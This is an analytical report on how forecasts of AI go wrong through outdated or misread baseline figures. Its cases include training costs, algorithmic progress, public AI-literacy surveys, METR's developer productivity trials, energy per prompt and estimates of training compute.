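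Even so, most of the error came from the growth rate. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years. Starting from $35 million, that makes the largest run of 2050 cost about $300 million. Grok 4 passed that 25 years early. If the superforecasters had started from $190 million and kept the same slow growth, they would have forecast $1.6 billion for 2050. At 2.4-fold annual growth, spending would rise from $190 million to that level in two and a half years.

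None of this explains why the superforecasters were so skeptical about transformative AI. The Direct Approach model gives a 53 percent probability by 2070 with their inputs, but their median was 3.75 percent when the institute asked them directly. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65 percent, but the experts said 16 percent. Most of them presumably rejected the model itself, and correcting their figures for training costs and chip prices wouldn't have changed their minds about it.

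### Biological Anchors

Cotra's forecasts of price and spending were part of the Biological Anchors report, which she wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The report was the most influential attempt of its time to predict when transformative AI would arrive. Its worst input was its estimate of a rate that was current when she wrote it.

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the computing done by a human brain or by all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She then estimated when developers would have that much compute, based on trends in its price, spending on it, and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with less compute. The model gave a probability of about 46 percent that enough compute would be available by 2050, which was also her overall median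 date. Two years later she moved that median to 2040.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, the source of the 44-fold figure in OpenAI's table. They rebuilt six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet, and counted the FLOP used. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra thought this overstated the progress that mattered, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow problem with a clear test, and no one could yet practice on transformative AI. So she assumed one halving every two to three and a half years.

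She acknowledged that this was weak. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, adding that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

In 2025, John Crox compared the rates that Cotra had assumed, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, with Epoch AI's data since 2020. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on his comparison. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of compute, but they had ignored the increasing length of training runs. They had also assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent, a tripling each year.

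Hernandez and Brown's halving time equals a 1.7-fold gain a year, so Cotra's estimate would have been far too low even if she had used their number unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the shortfall and their number for the rest. Astral Codex Ten attributes their low number to the task they measured, matching AlexNet, which had become easy and where the big savings had already been made. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had adjusted for the difference between a narrow task and a general one, but in the wrong direction.

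Effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grew 10.7-fold a year in Epoch AI's data, while Astral Codex Ten puts the rate that Cotra and Davidson assumed at 3.6-fold. GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, and transformative AI was roughly twelve orders of magnitude beyond that. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 12 / log₁₀ g years.

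| Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7× (Epoch AI's data) | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 4.7× (Epoch AI's growth in compute, 1.3× for algorithms) | 17.9 | 2038 |
| 3.6× (assumed rate according to Astral Codex Ten) | 21.6 | 2042 |
| 2.3× (Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025) | 33 | 2053 |

The 3.6 figure is suspicious because Astral Codex Ten gives the same number for the actual growth in compute before any algorithmic progress. One of the two is probably a mistake. In Cotra's own inputs for the period after 2025, the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and spending doubles every 2.5 years. Combined with the slow algorithmic progress she assumed, that gives about 2.3-fold growth a year, which also produces a date closer to her published median. If she did assume a rate that low, the error was worse than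 usually reported.

A mistake about the starting point hardly matters over such a distance. If Cotra had been wrong by a factor of ten about the compute used for GPT-3, her forecast date would have moved by one year at the fastest rate in the table and by less than three years at the slowest.

Some readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, since a complicated model can depend on one or two inputs and her estimate of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought progress would be faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had entered the rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider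 most likely.

When Crox updated Davidson's model, its date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to about 2030. Part of the shift came from a new starting value. Crox guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and that change alone moved the date to 2032. Astral Codex Ten attributes the shift to Epoch AI's growth rates, but those alone moved the date only to late 2034. The starting value had such a large effect because Crox used it to calculate the distance to full automation, and his guess removed almost four of the orders of magnitude still to be crossed. He admitted that the guess was hard to ground in data.

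### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra's critics are comparing her rate of algorithmic progress with an uncertain figure. Researchers infer this progress from how well models perform and how much compute went into them, and different methods give very different estimates.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* directly checks the rate of algorithmic progress in two ways. The first is to find later models that match the capability of an earlier leading model with less training compute, and the second is to find later models that are more capable with a similar amount. The second method gives estimates from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's capability scale, a sixteenfold range. The first method also gives a very wide range.

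More data of the same kind might not improve estimates of algorithmic progress. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who collected language models from different years and fitted an equation relating each model's error to its size, training data and date. They counted any improvement that came with the date, for a given size and amount of data, as algorithmic progress. In doing so, they assumed that all developers in a given year had equally good algorithms, which is hard to believe.

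Leaving out the size of the model for simplicity, Whitfill writes the true relationship as

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β ε

where L is the model's error, B a constant, D the amount of training data and Y − Y₀ the number of years since a reference year. The last term, ε, is how much better a developer's algorithms are than the average for that year. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β. Ho and colleagues had no measurements of ε, and the fit goes wrong if ε is related to D.

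If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes improvements from the algorithms to the data. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low. The opposite bias is just as plausible. A company with excellent algorithms may not need much data to beat its rivals, while a company with weaker algorithms may compensate by using more. The fit then underestimates the usefulness of data and overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress.

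Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and amounts of data from the original paper and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of algorithms was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed developers differ, so they mainly show that the bias can be large.

There is some evidence about the direction of the selection bias. In experiments where researchers keep the algorithms fixed, β is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. If selection bias explained the whole difference, they would have overstated algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Whitfill calls this estimate a first pass and lists reasons for doubting it. Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data, and the two kinds of study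 could differ for many other reasons.

A correction of that size would make Cotra's 30 percent too high. If the logarithm of the threefold annual gain is nine times too big, algorithms improve by only 13 percent a year. Effective compute then grows about fourfold a year, and twelve orders of magnitude take almost 20 years instead of 11.7. This is an extreme case, and it applies a result about data efficiency to compute as well, but nobody can rule out a smaller correction. Whitfill proposes addressing the problem with experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random.

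### A baseline that doubled in 2026

Forecasters still run into the problem they had with GPT-4. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The survey used a baseline of 1.5 hours for the best AI system's 80 percent time horizon. That value doubled to three hours on May 8.

A panelist who answered in April could not have looked up the new value. If that panelist started from 1.5 hours and had the growth rate right, the forecast is late by exactly one doubling time. Anyone can correct for this because the baseline is on record. The superforecasters' $35 million forecast in 2022 can't be corrected the same way, because the question asked what the largest experiment would cost in the future but didn't ask what each of them thought it cost already.

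## What people believe about the present state of AI

Some of the superforecasters of 2022 used old chip prices even though they had months to look things up. Most people never look such figures up. A few surveys and one experiment have directly tested what people believe about the current state of AI, but some of them scored people against answers that were as doubtful as their own.

### A true-or-false quiz

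In a widely reported quiz designed by the research institute Ai2, 1,547 US adults marked 20 statements about AI "true", "false" or "don't know". Only 16 percent passed. In Ai2's *America needs AI literacy now*, Nicole DeCario concluded that most Americans are "AI illiterate".

The survey interviews took place in July 2021, sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but the survey is easy to mistake for a more recent one. GeekWire's *Survey suggests 84% of Americans are illiterate about AI* dates the interviews to July 13 to 15, and the same story appeared that December in Cosmic Log as *Are you illiterate about AI?* (2021). Ai2's page is dated January 19, 2023, and places the survey in "late 2021". Another write-up, *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, is undated and describes the survey as new.

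The pass rate is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because people could pass by guessing. A person who flipped a coin for every statement would have a 25 percent chance of getting at least 12 right and a 13 percent chance of getting at least 13 right. *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* gives the pass mark as 12, but Ai2's "above 60%" would make it 13. People who said they didn't know couldn't score by luck, so they did worse on average than people with the same knowledge who guessed.

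Most people knew that smart speakers use AI (78 percent) and that AI learns from large amounts of data (73 percent). Most of the answers that Ai2 marked wrong were overestimates of what AI could do. Seventy-nine percent believed AI could write basic software by itself, and 64 percent believed it could transcribe conversations as well as a human adult.

Probably neither belief was wrong in July 2021. Two weeks before the interviews, GitHub had released a preview of Copilot, which writes code from a description. A week later, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8 percent of a set of short programming problems on its first attempt, and 70.2 percent with a hundred attempts per problem. Whether that counts as writing basic software "by itself" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase, but it was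 hard to defend calling the claim simply false.

Microsoft researchers had reported in 2016 that their system made about as many errors as professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls. Those recordings were fairly clean, and the result may not have held for a noisy meeting with five people. But the statement compared AI with an ordinary adult, who is probably worse at transcription than a professional.

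If the key had marked both statements true, people who answered "true" would have gained a point on each and people who answered "false" would have lost one, so the average score would have risen by at least 0.86 points out of 20. That wouldn't have made most people experts, but it would have moved some from failing to passing.

Even Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, wasn't sure of some answers. According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, he hesitated over whether AI could read chest X-rays as accurately as a radiologist. He had helped build a system that performed about as well as radiologists in a study, but such systems often do worse outside the laboratory. The statement didn't specify the setting, so it had no single correct answer.

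Other items have become dated since the survey. About half of the respondents said that AI couldn't drive a car as well as a person, which was correct at the time. Morris (2026), in *VET*, writes that self-driving cars now have better safety records than human drivers, citing data from Waymo, which operates such cars. The comparison applies only to the places where Waymo drives, so "AI can drive a car as well as a human" is still too vague to mark true or false, but "false" is no longer the safe answer.

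The answer key to a quiz about AI is a set of baseline values, so it needs as-of dates like any other. In 2021, someone who thought AI could already write simple programs had a better starting point for forecasting 2022 than the people who marked the quiz.

### Beliefs about chatbots

*How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Only 28 percent chose the answer marked correct, that it guesses what words should come next from patterns it has learned. Forty-five percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it follows a script, and 6 percent thought a person in the background writes the reply. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent correct.

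People apparently learn little about how a product works from using it every day. The answer key is somewhat out of date here too, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A user who sees a list of links has some reason to think the system looked something up. The system still composes the answer itself, so it can be wrong even when it has found the right page.

Most people know that it can be wrong. In May 2025, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US and found that 70 percent thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, put more detailed statements to 2,519 US adults in October 2025:

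| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong | 74% | 20% | 5% |
| An AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way | 15% | 36% | 49% |
| An AI connected to the internet will never make things up | 9% | 24% | 68% |

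These statements are less outdated than Ai2's because they concern whether AI can fail at all, and that will take a long time to change. For the same reason, they reveal very little about what people think the baseline values are. Someone who thinks chatbots get one fact in 100 wrong would agree with the first two statements, and so would someone who thinks they get 40 wrong. A forecaster needs the error rate of a particular model on a particular kind of question, and neither survey asked people to estimate one.

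People also have different things in mind when they answer questions about "AI". In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29 percent of US adults surveyed in February named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Eom and colleagues gave their respondents a description of AI that included self-driving cars and apps that recommend films. The average answer to a survey question about how capable "AI" is therefore combines opinions about different technologies.

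Morris sorts opinions about AI partly by how effective they imply it is now and partly by how fast they expect it to improve, which is close to the distinction between a baseline value and a current rate. She observes that in most popular narratives, people who think AI is weak also tend to think it is improving slowly, while people who think it is powerful tend to expect rapid gains. Her analysis of public debate is not based on measurements, but the superforecasters who believed training costs had stayed at $10 million fit the pattern.

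### Quizzes that ask for a range

Anderljung's *AI Calibration Training* asks players for 90 percent intervals on questions about compute, dates, benchmarks and costs. Unlike true-or-false answers, intervals make it possible to tell a confident mistake from a near miss. Each question is worth up to 100 points. A player earns a base score if the range contains the answer and a bonus if the range is narrow, and loses points in proportion to the size of a miss.

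Someone who plays this well has the skill a forecaster needs when no exact figure exists. But the result means little unless the player answers many questions. On ten questions, a perfectly calibrated player's ranges will contain seven or fewer of the answers about 7 percent of the time, just by bad luck.

Stanford also has a quiz, which *Test Your AI Knowledge* (Lynch, 2025) introduced in April 2025 to accompany that year's AI Index. Neither quiz comes with published results, so we don't know how well calibrated people are about the present state of AI. Such quizzes also go out of date quickly. The Stanford quiz takes its answers from a report that covers AI up to early 2025 at the latest, so a player who answered with today's figures would lose points.

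### Sixteen developers and a stopwatch

The most careful test of belief against fact concerns how much time AI saves people, which they experience directly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran it at METR as a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The researchers recruited 16 software developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (public code that anyone may use and improve). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Defining the tasks in advance mattered because some earlier studies had counted lines of code or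 code submissions, which AI can increase without getting more work done.

When a coin flip assigned a task to the AI-allowed group, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, which were among the best available at the time. They recorded their screens and earned $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each took two hours on average.

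Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (expected time with AI allowed) / (expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. They also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result and paid them for accuracy.

| | Change in time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 37 minutes |
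| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI, but after months of work they still believed it had made them faster. Becker and colleagues estimated that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent. Even the low end is far from the speedup the developers perceived. The raw averages showed a 34 percent slowdown, which Becker and colleagues adjusted down because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be a little harder.

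The developers generally knew which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the difference AI made. A developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

The recordings suggest that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects, and the unreliability of the AI. They warned that the sample was too small to determine how much each contributed.

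All of this limits how widely the result applies. A developer starting a small new project, or working in unfamiliar code, might well have saved time even in early 2025. The finding about self-assessment probably applies more widely, although it too comes from only 16 people. That finding is also a reason to be careful with AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

### The 2026 update

The 19 percent slowdown was measured with AI tools from February to June 2025. METR began a second experiment that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

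Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates are unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Such tasks would show a large speedup. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

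The missing people and tasks make AI look less useful than it is, so METR considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The update itself is more cautious, describing the data as only "very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A fair baseline for early 2026 would be that AI saved experienced open-source developers some time, but no one had measured how much.

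From February to April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, about how much more valuable their work had become with AI. Their answers came to 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the trial results, because value and speed are different quantities. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour, which would have taken a week by hand, has not gained a week's worth of value if she would never have built the chart otherwise. Even if the two quantities were the same, 1.4 to 2 times would mean 29 to 50 percent less time, well beyond METR's central estimates. The gap might be real, since the trial missed the heaviest users, or it might come from the same overconfidence that the first trial exposed, and the survey results can't be used to determine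 which.

Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes online posts that soon followed the update and claimed that new METR research had found an 18 percent productivity boost. The number came from ten returning developers, and the posts left out the interval around it, the 47 other developers and METR's warning. They also treated an 18 percent reduction in time as an 18 percent gain in productivity, when it is a 22 percent gain in output per hour. Bowley overstates a little himself when he writes that developers now won't work without AI. METR thought that such refusals affected a minority of developers and tasks.

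### Electricity per prompt

For two years, almost every source put a chatbot's electricity use at about 3 watt-hours per prompt, or ten times as much as a Google search.

*The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (De Vries, 2023) used two sources to estimate that an exchange with a language model takes 3 watt-hours. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, had told Reuters that an exchange probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and Google had put the energy used by a search at 0.3 watt-hours in 2009. But Hennessy was talking about money rather than energy, and Google's figure was fourteen years old.

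The other calculation started from an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers and answered 195 million requests a day. If every server drew its full rated 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, together they would use 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours per request. De Vries called this an upper limit. The International Energy Agency (IEA) and many journalists then repeated 2.9 watt-hours as the typical figure.

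In February 2025, Joshua You of Epoch AI estimated that a typical question to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, used about 0.3 watt-hours. He assumed that the model used 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) for each token, with two operations per parameter, and that an answer was 500 tokens long. An H100 chip running at a tenth of its peak speed would take about one second to do the resulting 10^14 operations. At roughly 1,050 watts, including the chip's share of power for the server and cooling, that second would use 0.29 watt-hours. The estimate rises to around 2.5 watt-hours for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 40 for one of 100,000.

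Companies published their own figures later that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what counted as a query or which equipment he had included. Google explained its figure in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, including idle machines, ordinary processors and cooling. The figure for the active AI chips alone was 0.10 watt-hours.

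The widely quoted estimate of 3 watt-hours per prompt may have been reasonable in 2023, at least for some chatbots. Google reported that its figure for the median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in the spring of 2024. The bigger mistake was to keep quoting the 3 watt-hour estimate in 2025, when it was about ten times too high.

The newer figures also have limits. A median does not depend on how heavy the heaviest prompts are, so multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give a total. Google's figure leaves out images and video. None of these estimates uses a definition of "prompt" that covers a programming agent working for an hour on one instruction.

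OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. That would use 0.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year at Altman's average of about 0.3 watt-hours per prompt, or 2.7 terawatt-hours at 3 watt-hours per prompt. The tenfold difference matters when comparing a chatbot with a search engine, but much less when forecasting data-center electricity use, which is hundreds of terawatt-hours a year.

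### Data centers

Since before chatbots existed, people have overestimated how much electricity computers use. In the Forbes article *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, Huber and Mills (1999) claimed that the internet already used 8 percent of US electricity. They expected half of the grid to power the digital economy within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation that year and found the result about eight times too high. One of the larger errors was that Huber and Mills had assumed a PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when a typical PC and monitor drew less than 200. Banks and politicians still repeated the 8 percent figure, especially during California's power shortages of 2000 and 2001. Ten years later, data centers used about 2 percent of US electricity.

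Forecasters in the 2010s made a different mistake by scaling up old figures for data centers' electricity use in line with internet traffic. This accounted for the growth in demand for computing but left out improvements in efficiency. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the total from counts of servers, drives and network equipment, and found that the world's data centers used 205 terawatt-hours in 2018. That was only 6 percent more than in 2010, although the amount of computing had grown by 550 percent, because electricity per unit of computing had fallen by about a fifth every year.

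After the flat period, data-center electricity use rose quickly. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that it grew about 12 percent a year from 2017, reaching about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Anyone still assuming from Masanet and colleagues that it barely grows would have put the 2024 figure at about half that. Two more years of 12 percent growth would bring it to about 520 terawatt-hours in 2026.

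Those totals cover all data centers, including those that store email and stream films. Quoting 415 terawatt-hours as AI's electricity use would repeat the error of 1999 in a new form, by attributing the electricity consumed by many uses of computers to just one.

### How the wrong values arise

The errors in these cases have a handful of causes, and they differ a good deal in size.

| Cause | Case | Size of the error |
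|---|---|---|
| Old data | Using a year-old figure for a Gemini prompt | 33× |
| Repetition without the source | The internet's share of US electricity, 1999 | 8× |
| Mixed units or scope | Counting only the AI chips for a Gemini prompt | 2.4× |
| Self-assessment | Developers' sense of their time with AI | 1.5× |
| Judging by a free or old model | Free ChatGPT users before August 2025 | Not measured |

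The last row needs some explanation. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Almost a year later, Altman wrote that fewer than 1 percent of free users had been using such models on a given day. The share rose to 7 percent after GPT-5 began to choose the model for them. So for most of that year, nearly everyone who judged AI by the free version of ChatGPT was judging a kind of model that was no longer the best at mathematics or programming. This probably made them underestimate AI, but Altman's figures don't measure what people believed.

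Someone who concludes from METR's first trial that AI slows programmers down is making the same mistake of relying on outdated evidence. The study is good, but the models in it date from early 2025.

The causes also reinforce one another. As people repeat a number, they drop its date, which makes old data hard to recognize. They also drop its definition, so an upper limit for ChatGPT's early servers becomes the typical figure for a prompt to any chatbot. Going back to the source can correct these errors, but not errors in self-assessment, where the source is a person's own impression. Only a comparison with work done without AI can correct those, and such comparisons are becoming harder to run.

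### Language models as forecasters

More and more people ask language models for such figures, or for forecasts based on them. A model is trained on text up to a certain date, its training cutoff, so its information is already out of date when it is released. If the model treats that information as current, its forecasts of AI will start from old values, much as the superforecasters' did.

A language model's answers are often more out of date than its training cutoff suggests. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, asked models questions whose answers change over time. Llama 2, whose training text ran into 2022, tended to give answers that had been correct around 2019. When the researchers trained it to answer as of 2022, its performance improved by up to 62 percent, so it had much of the newer information but wasn't using it.

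In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared models with successive versions of the same documents and found that a model's knowledge often matched versions from well before its stated cutoff. They attribute this to the many older pages in newly gathered web collections, and to methods for removing duplicates that miss near-copies of old versions. People also keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the most recent months are always thinly covered.

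Giving a model current news should help. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, using questions from forecasting websites. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The best model on its own scored 0.208. A system that searched for recent news articles, reasoned about them and averaged several forecasts scored 0.179, and the human crowd scored 0.149. The researchers had also trained the system specifically for forecasting, so the news does not explain all of the improvement. The models in these three studies are now old, and newer ones may handle dates better.

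A model that uses search can still be misled by an undated page. For example, a model looking up what Americans know about AI might find *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, which presents its survey as new and respondents' belief that AI can write basic software as wrong. Nothing on the page shows that the survey is from 2021.

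## Compute and training cost reconstructed from partial evidence

Training compute figures often can't be checked against a source, because the companies behind the leading models rarely disclose how much they used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which covers the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026, finds that even developers who release their models openly often don't disclose the hardware they used.

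### Counting the operations

One way to estimate training compute starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token.

The other way starts from the machines:

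training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed used for the model's arithmetic. It is usually under half, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Meta published the inputs to both formulas for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported that training took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, with utilization of 38 to 43 percent depending on the stage. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 41 percent utilization, the figure for the main stage on 16,000 chips, the second formula gives 4.5×10^25 FLOP, 19 percent more than the first.

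Two factors probably explain most of the gap between the estimates. The chip-hours probably include time when the chips were not training. Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions, and training progressed a little over 90 percent of the time. Subtracting a tenth for lost time lowers the second estimate to about 4.05×10^25. The first formula also omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. For a model of Llama's dimensions processing passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds roughly 4 to 8 percent, raising the first estimate to between 3.9 and 4.1×10^25. The agreement is partly luck, since those 54 days may not be typical and the chip-hours may include some later fine-tuning. But for a model with published inputs, 10 or 20 percent is about the largest error to expect.

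Much larger errors come from looking up the wrong peak speed. Epoch AI warns that Nvidia normally advertises its chips' speed "with sparsity", which is double the speed that applies to most uses. The higher figure assumes that half of a model's weights are zero in a fixed pattern, so that the chip can skip them, and most frontier training runs don't work that way. The H100's sparse 16-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Using that figure in the formula gives an estimate of 9×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B.

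1,979 trillion operations per second is also the H100's speed for 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which is the speed that defines an H100-equivalent. Llama was trained with 16-bit numbers, so using a correct figure from a table of H100-equivalents would still double the answer.

Chip names can also cause counting errors of a factor of two. A GB200 "superchip" contains two of Nvidia's B200 chips, but the GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 B200s, not 72 GB200s. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. The figure comparable with counts of older chips was three million.

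The first formula fails in a different way for a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct answer is 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all the parameters gives 6×10^25, which is 18 times too high and would make DeepSeek-V3's training run larger than Llama 3.1 405B's.

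### Models with no published inputs

For a closed model, analysts usually start with the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP and 246 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s, these figures imply an ordinary utilization of 28 percent if training used 8-bit numbers, or a remarkably high 57 percent if it used 16-bit numbers. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the number format would be uncertain about the training compute by a factor of two, before accounting for uncertainty about utilization.

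Analysts can also estimate a closed model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They fit a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. But better algorithms also raise scores. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer who is a year ahead of the models behind the curve will seem to have used three times as much compute as it did. A small model trained on a larger one's answers will also look bigger than it is. These estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

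Spending gives something closer to an upper bound on training compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) attributes about 900,000 H100-equivalents to OpenAI's research and development in 2025. Suppose OpenAI kept a fleet of that size for a year and used a tenth of it for final training runs, about the share Denain and Wu found for 2024. At 30 percent utilization in 8-bit precision, those runs would total about 1.7×10^27 FLOP, a little over three times Grok 4's training compute. But a share of a twentieth or a quarter would be equally defensible, and the calculation doesn't show how the total divides among models.

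Epoch AI grades the compute estimates in its model database by uncertainty. The 90 percent interval is a factor of about 3 in either direction for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 30 for a "speculative" one. When training compute grows fivefold a year, those factors equal eight months, 17 months and just over two years of growth.

Compute and training cost are hardest to establish for the newest models. There seems to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which topped Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A summary of findings that Epoch AI updated in or after September still names Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. But the summary is out of date on at least one point, since the largest data center it lists has less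 than half the capacity of the current largest.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the fivefold annual growth rate in training compute comes mostly from older runs. Extending that rate from Grok 4 would put the largest run at about 5×10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, but this estimate assumes that the older trend has continued.

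### Counting the world's chips

The total supply of AI chips is easier to estimate than any single training run, because the companies that sell most of them report their revenue every quarter.

To estimate Nvidia's chip sales, Epoch AI starts with the company's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip generations using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price per chip. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. By this method, the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) brought in about $126 billion through October 2025, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

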